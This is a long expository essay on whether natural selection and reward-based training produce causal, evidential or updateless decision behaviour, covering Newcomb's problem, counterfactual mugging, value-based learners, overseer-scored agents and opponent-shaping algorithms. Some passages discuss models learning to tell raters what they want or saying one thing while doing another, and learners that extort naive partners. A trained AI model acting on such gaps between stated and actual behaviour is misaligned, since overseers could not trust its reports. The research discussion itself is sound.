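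In an evenly split population of 10,000, luck typically moves the shares by about half a percentage point in one generation. An advantage, s, of one in ten million moves them by 0.0000025 points. This effect always goes in the same direction, so it would add up given enough time, but luck alone will usually eliminate one of the two types within on the order of N generations, where N is the population size. Selection therefore matters only if N × s is around 1 or more. *GTDrift* (2024) gives the same rule, with N as the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance acts on a population and is often well below the headcount.

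The effective sizes of the four species in the table come from *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021), and the row for 10,000 agents matches the size of Topper's populations. The third column is for the one-in-a-million problem and assumes that mutation turns each procedure into the other equally often and that agents are replaced one at a time. Under these assumptions, the better procedure prevails e^(N × s) times as long as the worse one. The last column gives the problem frequency at which a 10% gain makes N × s equal 1.

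| Population | Effective size | Time the better procedure prevails | Problem must make up at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 10,000 | 50.0% | 1 interaction in 1,000 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 50.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 52.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 73% | 1 in 1 million |
| *E. coli* | 400 million | almost 100% | 1 in 40 million |

Microbial population sizes give a sense of scale, although microbes such as yeast do not play against predictors. If a problem arises in one interaction in a million, only a population as large as that of *E. coli* would reliably keep the better procedure.

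Even a very large population can lose a procedure that does better in Newcomb's problem if it requires more thinking. If the extra thinking lowers an agent's fitness by one part in a million, the loss is ten times the gain from Newcomb's problem, which leaves a net disadvantage of nine parts in ten million. Selection cannot remove a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds the power of drift, which *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (2022) puts at 1/N for organisms with a single copy of each gene, where N is the population size. The procedure can therefore survive by chance in populations below about 1.1 million, but selection removes it from much larger ones. The gain would offset the loss if Newcomb's problem made up one interaction in 100,000.

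### Winning on other problems

Horwich (1985) argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle whether causal or evidential decision theory is right, because the two give the same results in normal circumstances. For example, an animal may find food 60% of the time at one site and 30% at another. The probability of food given that it goes to the first site is also the probability that going there would bring it food, so both theories use the same numbers. Selection can make the animal forage well without affecting whether it would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

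A procedure's answer to Newcomb's problem is then a by-product of whatever made it good for foraging. Suppose the procedure that does worse against predictors is also 0.1% better at some everyday task that makes up one interaction in a hundred. Averaged over all interactions, its gain from that task is one in 100,000, a hundred times its loss from the rare problem. The procedure will spread, along with its answer to Newcomb's problem.

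Selection across many games at once can produce such side effects. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke let choice mechanisms compete, each combining a way of representing a game's payoffs with a method for choosing an act. Some of these mechanisms could gain an advantage from regret, which is how far a payoff falls short of the best available against the partner's act.

Minimising regret can help an agent in some games. Suppose act A scores 9 against A and 2 against B, while act B scores 4 against A and 3 against B, and agents know nothing about their partners. A cautious agent, which maximises its worst-case score, plays B because B guarantees at least 3. An agent that minimises its greatest possible regret plays A, which can fall short of the better act by at most 1, whereas B can fall short by 5. In an evenly split population, the regret-minimisers average 5.5 and the cautious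 agents 3.5. But regret-minimisers do worse than the cautious agents if they make up less than a sixth of the population, and in the prisoner's dilemma both kinds defect, so neither has an advantage. Which rule wins therefore depends on how common each game is and on the existing mix of agents in the population.

### Choices that nobody reaches

A choice can also go untested within a problem that agents meet every day. Gale and colleagues simplified the ultimatum game to two offers. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both nothing otherwise. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept low ones. The replicator equations are

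- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The factor 1 − x in the second equation is the share of proposers who make low offers. When it is zero, responders who would accept a low offer earn the same as those who would refuse, so y can take any value. High offers remain the better choice for proposers as long as y is below two thirds. Populations with y at 10% and at 60% therefore behave the same way, but a slight increase in y would make low offers the better choice only in the second. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, found that equilibria that differ only in such unreached choices form connected sets, whose stability can depend critically on small disturbances.

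In Gale and colleagues' model, a small fraction of players in each role mistakenly learn a strategy suited to some other game. In the two-offer game, these players choose each option half the time. Their mistakes also cause a kind of drift, but unlike genetic drift, it has a direction. Proposers' mistakes produce a few low offers, which reward responders who accept them. Responders' mistakes push y towards one half, where high offers are still best.

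High offers can last only if responders are at least about 5.8 times as prone to mistakes as proposers. If they are ten times as prone, the population can settle with almost all offers high and about 53% of responders willing to accept a low one. If both roles are equally prone, the share of responders willing to accept a low offer rises past two thirds and low offers take over. Only the ratio matters when mistakes are rare, so even very rare mistakes can decide whether the high-offer equilibrium survives.

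The payoffs also matter. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers would earn proposers more than high ones even if half the responders refused them. High offers would then collapse whatever the ratio, unless responders' mistakes were heavily biased towards refusal. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions that such small games are more informative when tied explicitly to the full game. In Gale and colleagues' full version, with 40 units to divide and 40 possible offers, populations often settled on an offer of 9 or 10.

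### Selection on whole policies

An agent inherits more than its next act. It inherits a policy, which specifies an act for each signal it might receive, and selection acts on the policy's average payoff over all of them. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks which policy this favours. His example is an animal that forages where half the time there is no predator, a third of the time there is a snake, and a sixth of the time a leopard. An alarm tells it that a predator is present but not which. These are its payoffs in offspring:

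| | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

An animal that ignores the alarm and always stays averages 5. One that guards against the worst case flees when it hears the alarm, and averages 5.67. A Bayesian animal updates its probabilities when it hears the alarm. A snake is then twice as likely as a leopard, so the animal climbs, and it averages 6.33.

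Okasha proves that no policy can beat the Bayesian one in problems of this kind. A policy's average payoff is a sum with one term for each signal, and each term depends only on what the policy does when that signal arrives. The best policy therefore chooses the best act for each signal separately, given what the signal shows. This result concerns behaviour, so an animal that simply climbs whenever it hears an alarm does just as well without any beliefs to update.

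The proof also assumes that risks are independent across individuals. If risks are shared, as when a harsh winter hits everyone at once, selection works against policies whose results vary a lot, and an agent with biased probabilities may do better than a Bayesian.

Okasha's sum has a separate term for each signal because an agent's payoff depends only on the state of the world and the act it takes. This assumption fails when there are accurate predictors. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, what an agent would do on seeing a full box affects whether the box is full. Selection then favours the policy that is best as a whole, even if one of its acts looks like a mistake after the signal arrives. Philosophers call a procedure updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything, as functional agents do in the transparent problem.

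Some decision theorists have argued on these grounds that evolution favours updateless behaviour in general, citing revenge as an example. Taking revenge hurts the avenger and does not undo the original injury, but people who foresee revenge may refrain from causing the injury. The avenger resembles an agent who finds the large box empty and leaves the small one anyway, because a predictor would have filled the large box for someone sure to do that. People need not reason this way for the disposition to spread, since anger can produce the same behaviour. Part of the benefit is causal, because revenge builds a reputation. The argument works only if people are more vengeful than reputation alone would justify, which is hard to measure.

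Revenge that deters perfectly is never carried out, so it is also an unreached choice. Whether the disposition to take revenge drifts depends on what potential attackers know. If they can tell which individuals are vengeful, anyone who loses the disposition is attacked at once, and selection maintains it. If they know only how vengeful people are on average, a forgiving individual is as safe as everyone else. Forgiveness can then spread by chance until attacks become worthwhile, much as leniency did among the fair players.

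### Counterfactual mugging, met often and met once

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov, describes a purer case of a policy whose parts conflict. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

Before the toss, a disposition to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying brings nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing, and updateless decision theory recommends paying. An agent that follows functional decision theory also pays. A causal agent that knew about the game before the toss could sign a contract that fines it $1,000 for refusing, but Nesov stipulates that the agent learns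 of the game only after the coin has landed.

If Omega visits often and tosses a separate coin for each agent, those who pay earn on average $4,950 more per visit than those who refuse, and they quickly take over the population.

Now suppose that one coin toss decides for the whole population in each generation, and that everyone has $1,000 from other sources. Payers leave 11 times as many successors as refusers after heads and 0.9 times as many after tails. One heads makes up for 22 tails, so after ten generations payers are behind only if every toss was tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Payers still come to outnumber refusers in the long run unless everyone's other income is below about $101, because then a single tails leaves payers with almost nothing.

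The outcome is different if Omega comes only once. In a population where half would pay, the payers' share drops to 47% if the coin lands tails for everyone and rises to 92% if it lands heads. Nesov's postscript makes the deal unique and has the coin land tails in practically all possible worlds, so no payer ever receives the $10,000 and the expected gain of $4,950 never affects anyone's payoff. Selection doesn't distinguish payers from refusers before the visit, and it favours refusers afterwards.

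Frequent visits from Omega don't determine which procedure spreads, either. According to the wiki, a causal agent also seems to have reason to pay if the game recurs, because paying now may improve its chance of getting $10,000 next time. This requires Omega to base its predictions on the agent's record. Such an agent will refuse if it knows that a visit is Omega's last, whereas an updateless agent will still pay. If agents rarely know which visit is the last, the two procedures earn nearly the same.

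A commenter on Nesov's post proposed an everyday version. Two lottery tickets are left, and one of them is worth $10,000. Your neighbour buys you one for $100 while you are out, and it loses. Many people would repay him. But another commenter pointed out that you have a long-term relationship with the neighbour, which gives even a causal agent a reason to repay.

Another commenter imagined "No-mega", a predictor that rewards the opposite policy by giving $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a fraction p of visits come from No-mega, payers average $4,950 × (1 − p) per visit and refusers average $10,000 × p, so payers do better only if p is below about one third. Defenders of paying reply that the problem stipulates Omega, and that nobody has any reason to expect No-mega. That is a fair reply about what to do when Omega appears, but selection depends on which predictors agents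 actually meet. If they never meet either one, selection favours neither policy.

### Would a compact procedure carry over?

The calculations so far assume that an agent's verdict in a rare problem can vary independently of everything else. Someone might object that no creature or program has a separate rule for every problem, and that selection on common problems would produce a compact general procedure that also decides the rare ones.

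This is plausible, but it doesn't settle which verdict would carry over. "Choose the act with the best effects", "choose the act that is the best news" and "choose the best policy" are all compact, and in ordinary foraging they all recommend the same site. Okasha's animal that climbs at every alarm follows a rule more compact than any of these, but that rule gives no verdict in problems with predictors.

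Horwich counts the relative complexity of causal theory as a reason to reject it. If that complexity made a causal procedure harder to run, selection could favour evidential agents even where no predictor had ever appeared. But a theory that is simple to state is not always easy to follow. To avoid abstaining in the smoking problem, an evidential agent may need the detailed knowledge of its own motives that the tickle defence requires.

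When costs are equal as well, the outcome depends on the population's history. A neutral type's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share, so if 10% of a population is evidential and the rest is causal, the evidential agents have a 10% chance. Over longer periods, the outcome also depends on how easily each procedure arises from the other. If copying errors turn evidential agents into causal ones twice as often as the reverse, the population will be causal two thirds of the time. A larger population does not change this, because there is no payoff difference for selection to act on. Two populations could forage equally well for a million generations and then make opposite choices when they first met a predictor. Trained models likewise have to be tested to find out what they do in such problems.

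## Does learning from reward produce causal or evidential behaviour?

Developers often train artificial agents by reward. In Newcomb-like problems, where a payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, this training can produce causal or evidential behaviour, depending on whether it compares single acts or whole policies.

### Comparing acts and comparing policies

Suppose an agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and both boxes otherwise. The predictor runs a copy of the agent once and puts 10,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The other box always holds 1,000. The agent and the copy randomize independently, so the opaque box is full with probability p whatever the agent does.

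| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One box earns | Two boxes earn | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 9,100 |

A trainer that compares whole policies uses only the last column. The average is 1,000 + 9,000p, which increases with p. If the trainer tries slightly altered agents and keeps the changes that raise the average, it ends up with an agent that always takes one box and gets 10,000.

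Reinforcement learning algorithms usually adjust the probabilities of individual acts instead. They sample an act, observe the reward, and make the act more likely if it did better than the alternatives. At every value of p, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more than taking one, so this update lowers p until the agent always takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

The act-level update is wrong because it leaves out the copy's draw. As p rises, the agent's expected reward falls at a rate of 1,000 through its own choices and rises at a rate of 10,000 through the copy's, so the true rate is 9,000. An algorithm given the information that the predictor runs its policy could include both draws in its update, and it would learn to take one box.

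The same split appears in the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent and its copy each cooperate with probability p, the policy averages 4 + 3p at the standard payoffs, so an algorithm that compares policies learns to cooperate. An algorithm that compares acts learns to defect, because defecting earns 3 more than cooperating at every p. The first ends up acting as a functional agent would and the second as a causal agent would, though neither contains a theory of rational choice.

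### Learners with out-of-date estimates

Value-based learners store an estimate of the reward for each act and usually choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) studied them in environments where rewards can depend directly on the policy. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they showed that such learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may fail to converge to the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that has settled on it. In the example with the copy, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, so a value-based learner that converges must converge to that policy.

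However, the learner may never settle on one act. Suppose it picks at random in a tenth of its choices, so it takes its favoured act 95% of the time. While it favours one box, its estimate for one box approaches 9,500, and its occasional random choices of two boxes push that estimate towards 10,500. Once two boxes look better, it switches. The opaque box is then usually empty, so the estimate for two boxes starts to fall. The estimate for one box barely moves, because the learner now rarely takes one box. One box soon looks better again, and the learner switches back.

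If each result changes the estimates only slightly, this learner favours one box more than 99% of the time but never converges. Its estimate for one box still reflects what that choice earned under an earlier policy, which keeps it from settling on two boxes. A learner that started with low estimates and a preference for two boxes would keep that preference, with estimates of about 1,500 for two boxes and 500 for one.

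In other problems, learners fail to converge from any starting point. One example is a version of Death in Damascus in which surviving is worth 10, fleeing subtracts 1, and Death chooses a city by running a copy of the traveller. If the traveller stays 95% of the time, staying earns 0.5 on average and fleeing earns 8.5. If she flees 95% of the time, staying earns 9.5 and fleeing −0.5. The only ratifiable policy is to stay with probability 0.55. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate cannot maintain that mixture, so it keeps switching between staying and fleeing. The ratifiable policy is also slightly worse than the best one, which is to stay with probability 0.525 and earns 4.51 on average instead of 4.50.

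### Doing what has worked before

Decision theories are hard to test because nobody can observe what an agent would have got by acting differently. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, notes that an agent can still follow the law of effect, choosing the act that was followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. He shows, with a proof he calls trivial, that this amounts to evidential decision theory. The average reward that followed an act estimates the expected reward conditional on that act, which is what an evidential agent maximises.

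Suppose a predictor foresees the act itself and is right 90% of the time. Past one-boxers averaged 9,000 and past two-boxers 2,000, so an agent that goes by this record takes one box. With the predictor that runs a copy of the agent, two-boxing averages 1,000 more in the record of an agent with a fixed p, so an agent that goes by the record takes two boxes. Evidential theory agrees in both cases. In the second, an evidential agent that knows its own p learns nothing more about the box from its act, as in the tickle defence.

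How an agent interprets "similar structure" matters when its policy has changed over time. Suppose half of the recorded choices come from a period when p was 90% and half from a period when it was 10%. Most one-box choices then come from the period when the opaque box was usually full, and most two-box choices from the period when it was usually empty. Over the whole record, one-boxing averages 8,200 and two-boxing 2,800, although two-boxing averaged 1,000 more within each period. An agent will therefore take one box if it pools the periods and two if it treats them as different problems.

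The agent must also have tried both acts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a learner does not learn the value of acts it does not take. It can therefore know exactly what its own policy earns without finding out that another policy would earn more. For example, an agent that has always taken both boxes has no record of what it would earn by taking only one.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen tested simple, unmodified learners on a prisoner's dilemma and on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot decides whether to carry out a repair. The learners came to choose the acts with the highest expected utility. Mayer and colleagues concluded that what the designer rewards, and how, has the most influence on the agent's decisions. They suggested that getting different behaviour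 might require adding techniques from causal decision theory.

### When an overseer gives the reward

So far the reward has been the money itself. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score given by an overseer, who estimates how good the outcome is. Both the agent and the formula used for that estimate have a decision theory, and which one determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees.

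Suppose a predictor is 90% reliable and the boxes hold $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the overseer sees the payoff before scoring, the score reflects only the money. A causal agent then takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whichever formula the overseer uses.

If the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees only the act, an evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing. The act causes the score, so causal and evidential agents agree on how to maximise it, and both learn to act as the overseer's theory recommends. A causal overseer accepts that a one-boxer has probably won more money, but if she scores agents by their probable winnings, she trains them to take one box, which her own theory says is a mistake.

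Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have her assign scores before she sees the outcome, though this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. His proofs assume that the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision, and he leaves open which theory describes existing algorithms. He notes that reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose policies rather than single acts. But as the example with the copy shows, an algorithm can produce a policy and still improve it by comparing acts.

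### Agents that predict their own acts

An agent could also learn to predict itself together with its surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes embedded Bayesian agents, which have beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour, unlike ordinary Bayesian agents, which have beliefs only about their environment. An embedded agent therefore treats its own acts as evidence. If it cooperates, it assigns more probability to universes in which similar agents cooperate. Similarity may be common among AI systems, since many are instances of the same base model, and an agent can take advantage of it without reading its partner's code.

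Meulemans and colleagues designed these agents to reason evidentially, rather than having them learn to do so. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that evidential decision theory extends to sequences of choices in two natural ways, and causal decision theory in only one. An evidential agent can condition on its next act or on its whole policy. Meulemans and colleagues condition on the next act, because this opens new routes to cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities.

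In one of their examples, cooperation develops between two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each agent starts with a probability α that its partner is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the partner's policy was drawn independently from the same range. Because the agents are copies, they always act alike, and each matching round raises the probability they assign to being copies. With either the standard payoffs or the ones in the example, an agent cooperates once it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

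Suppose that α, the starting probability that the other agent is a copy, is 20%, and that, of the policies the agents consider possible, 50% would defect for at least one round against a defector, 35% for at least two and 20% for at least three. The probability of a copy rises to 33% after one round of mutual defection, 42% after two and 56% after three, so both agents cooperate from the fourth round onwards. This result depends on α. If α is 5% and 10% of the possible policies defect forever, the probability of a copy never rises above 35%, and the agents always defect.

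A defector that matched the agents for three rounds and kept defecting would gain only once, earning 10 in the fourth round. That mismatch would rule out the opponent being an exact copy, so the embedded agent would defect from then on.

Mutual cooperation in a single dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new equilibrium concepts:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts are linked to other agents' acts. What actually happens must not contradict those beliefs.
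- In an embedded equilibrium, the agents know one another's actual policies and share one account of how the others would have behaved if an agent had acted differently. Each policy must be best according to that account.

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which, under the shared account, one agent's deviation does not change the others' behaviour. Two copies can instead share an account under which, if one defects, the other does too. They then expect 4 from defecting and 7 from cooperating, so cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Since neither copy ever defects, they cannot learn from observation whether this account or the Nash one is right.

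Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in an infinitely repeated game with visible moves eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof assumes each agent gives some probability to the universe it inhabits, including its own and its partners' policies, and to every possible history of play. If all the agents also make the same predictions, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs treat the agents as unconnected, the result reduces to the older one that Bayesian agents approach Nash equilibrium.

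The assumption about the actual universe is hard to meet, because each agent's policy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose policies depend on their beliefs about it. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealised agents that consider every computable universe can meet the assumption, but no real computer could run such agents. The theorem also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since always defecting is an equilibrium for copies with a low α.

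The guarantee becomes much weaker when agents see only part of what happens and must learn what rewards their actions bring. Any fixed set of policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, if each agent believes that deviating would be disastrous and so never finds out otherwise. A causal agent can also cooperate with its copy because it wrongly believes that its own cooperation causes the copy to cooperate.

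### What language models say and what they do

Developers train language models on human writing before they train them by reward, so a model's training data may include arguments for every position on Newcomb's problem. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for testing models on such problems. It includes capability questions, which have a correct answer, and attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. Attitudes varied between models, and more capable models tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

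*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by counting how often they give the same answer to Newcomb-like questions. One attitude question asks whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. A capability question asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she faces the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time, so that is the baseline for interpreting the scores.

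Agreement doesn't show which theory the models favour, because two committed two-boxers agree as fully as two one-boxers. Agreement also mixes attitudes with competence. Another sample question supposes that a gene causes both heart attacks and late waking, and asks whether waking late causes heart attacks. The paper labels this an attitude question, but the answer is no under any decision theory.

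Wording can also confuse a model's decision procedure with its other traits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a "one-box tendency" among the behaviours that researchers try to strengthen or weaken by adjusting a model's internal activity. Its instructions are for the model to answer either as someone who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term outcomes, or as someone who is sceptical of them and wants immediate rewards. But a causal agent can trust the predictor completely, care only about the long term, and still take both boxes. A model that moves towards one box under these instructions may have become more trusting or more patient without changing its decision procedure.

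Behaviour in games provides separate evidence. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. An evidential reasoner would respond this way, but so would a model that favours its own kind or has picked up the idea from human writing. Varying the strength of the signal could help separate these explanations. If a partner matches the model's choice with probability m, a selfish evidential agent at the standard payoffs should start cooperating when m passes 75%, and should ignore similarity unrelated to the partner's choice. A causal agent that cares only about its own payoff should defect whatever the value of m.

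Incentives during training could also make a model's behaviour differ from its stated verdicts. If developers train two copies of a model against each other with act-level updates, and reward each copy only for its own points, the updates push both towards defection, as in the example with the probability p. If nobody scores what the model writes about decision theory, it may still recommend cooperating with an exact copy. Raters who score only written answers to decision puzzles are like Oesterheld's overseer who sees the act but not the outcome, so the model may learn to give the raters' verdicts. Neither kind of training guarantees that the model will act on its written answers when real payoffs are at stake.

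## Do agents that shape others' learning displace agents that only learn?

Act-level updates push two copies towards defection because each update treats the partner's behaviour as fixed. When agents meet repeatedly and both keep learning, an agent can instead choose its behaviour to influence what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and call an agent that ignores this influence a naive learner.

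Most of this research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play many rounds and see each other's past moves. A common simplification is that each move depends only on the previous round. Five probabilities then describe a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes. The best-known policy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect, but it is also an equilibrium for both to play tit-for-tat, which earns 7 per round at the standard payoffs.

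Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two policies and V₁ for player 1's average payoff. A naive learner repeatedly takes the step

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. This moves its policy in the direction that would raise its payoff if the partner's policy stayed the same.

Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3 in the current round. It raises the agent's expected payoff in the next round by 6 times the difference between its partner's probability of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if this difference exceeds one half, which is Hamilton's threshold again. The difference averages zero between randomly chosen policies, so early updates usually favour defection. Once both players defect whatever the other does, neither gains by cooperating.

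### Anticipating the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner known as LOLA that maximises its payoff after the partner's next update. It assumes that the partner will take a naive step of size η, and works out how its own policy affects that step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first added term is the naive step. The second is how much player 1 gains when the partner's policy changes, multiplied by how player 1's policy alters the direction in which the partner will change.

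Suppose player 2 cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. Player 1 answers cooperation with cooperation with probability t, and always answers defection with defection. It therefore cooperates in a fraction tq of rounds, and the payoffs are

- V₁ = 4 + (6 − 3t)q
- V₂ = 4 + (6t − 3)q

A naive player 1 reduces t because reciprocating lowers its own payoff at a rate of 3q. LOLA also accounts for how t affects the partner's learning, which adds η × (6 − 3t) × 6 to the update. With η = ⅛ and both q and t at one half, the two terms are −1.5 and about +3.4, so t rises. When t is above one half, a naive partner learns to cooperate more. Once the partner always cooperates, LOLA's updates settle at t = ⅔, where the partner gets 5 and the LOLA player gets 8.

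LOLA is consistent with causal decision theory because the shaper's present behaviour causes the partner's later behaviour. The naive learner mistakenly ignores that effect.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA learners on the repeated dilemma. When their payoffs are multiplied by 3 and increased by 10 to match the standard ones, the naive learners averaged about 4.1 and the LOLA learners about 6.8. The LOLA learners' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, against 21% for the naive learners. When the learners had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, the LOLA learners' match with tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

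### What later methods stopped assuming

LOLA assumes its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each learner assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA also needs access to the partner's policy, or an estimate of it, and looks only one step ahead.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed these limits by treating learning itself as a game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for one episode of the dilemma, and the partner updates by whatever rule it uses before the next episode. Their method, M-FOS, uses trial and error to maximise the total payoff over 100 episodes. It needs neither a model of the partner's learning rule nor derivatives of the partner's updates. In the dilemma it still had access to the partner's last policy, but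 in a more complex game it had access only to past play.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough. It then alternates between partial reciprocity and full defection, and the learner's updates are too small to keep pace with the switches. The learner ends up scoring 3.58 on the standard scale, less than it would have scored by always defecting.

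M-FOS uses one network to play the game and a second to steer the first. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this into Shaper, a single network whose memory carries over between episodes and has to hold both recent moves and signs of how the partner is changing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues derived an update that is correct on average, needs no higher-order derivatives and accounts for partners that learn from several noisy trials. Their agents also detect signs of the partner's learning in a long record of play.

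Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced the imagined update with a change to the quantity that ordinary training already uses. An act's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the average for that situation. Their agent uses the modified advantage

A*ₜ = A₁ₜ + βγ × (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁ₖ) × A₂ₜ

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the partner's advantages, γ discounts distant rounds, and β measures how sharply the partner favours its better options. The sum is positive if past rounds have gone well for the agent. In that case the agent learns to favour acts that benefit the partner, and otherwise it learns to avoid them.

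In the dilemma this produces something close to tit-for-tat. Suppose both players cooperate half the time, so each averages 5.5. A player's advantage from the last round is then +1.5 if both cooperated, +4.5 if only the player defected, −1.5 if both defected and −4.5 if only the player cooperated. It is positive exactly when the partner cooperated. With γ = 0.9 and βγ = 0.5, a round of mutual cooperation adds about 2 to the value of cooperating again, which outweighs the immediate disadvantage of 1.5 from cooperating.

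Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term can take a similar form, a product of the two players' advantages. Their own method still assumes that the partner maximises its expected payoff and chooses better actions more often, and it must estimate the partner's advantages. It also does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium, so it would not lead two agents at an equilibrium of constant defection to start cooperating.

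### Extortion and generosity

Lu and colleagues also found that M-FOS learned to approximate extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, against a partner that always switched to its best reply. Extortion is a zero-determinant strategy, meaning that it forces a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. It gives its user the larger share of any gain above mutual defection, while the partner still earns more the more it cooperates.

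A player with reciprocity t = 0.8 cooperates 0.8 times as often as its partner. If the partner cooperates at rate q, the player's payoff is V₁ = 4 + 3.6q and the partner's is V₂ = 4 + 1.8q, so the player always gains twice as much as its partner over the mutual-defection payoff of 4. A generous strategy cooperates whenever its partner cooperates and after a fifth of its partner's defections. Its payoff always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 7 by twice as much as its partner's. The table gives the long-run payoff of each row's strategy against each column's.

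| | Always defects | Extorts | Generous | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Extorts | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Generous | 3.4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 5.8 | 7 | 7 |

Generosity wins under selection, even though a generous player never earns more than its partner and an extorter never earns less. Generous players earn exactly 1 more than extorters in any mix of the two, because extorters get only 4 from each other.

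Generous players have trouble starting among unconditional defectors, where they need more than 25% of the population to spread. Extorters can help them. Because extorters earn the same as defectors, they may become common by chance, and generous players can invade once extorters exceed 37.5% of the population. But generous players, like DupocBot, are open to drift toward unconditional cooperators, and defectors can return once those cooperators exceed 37.5% of the population.

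Extorters do better if their partners are naive learners, who adapt to extortion by cooperating. A naive learner that has fully adapted to the extorter in the table gets 5.8 and the extorter gets 7.6, while two naive learners get about 4 each. Rare extorters therefore invade a population of naive learners. When extorters are common, however, they earn 4 with one another, while a naive learner earns 5.8 with them. The population settles at two thirds extorters and one third naive learners, with both types averaging 5.2.

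### Shapers in a population of naive learners

The fixed extorter can invade a population of naive learners but isn't evolutionarily stable, so naive learners survive alongside it. Based on their measured payoffs, converted to the standard scale, LOLA and M-FOS can invade a population of naive learners and are also stable against them.

| Shaper | Naive against naive | Shaper against naive | Naive against shaper | Shaper against shaper | Result |
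|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed extorter | 4 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 4 | lasting mix |
| LOLA (Foerster and colleagues) | 4.03 | 6.16 | 5.38 | 6.88 | LOLA takes over |
| M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | 4.06 | 8.47 | 3.58 | 6.97 | M-FOS takes over |

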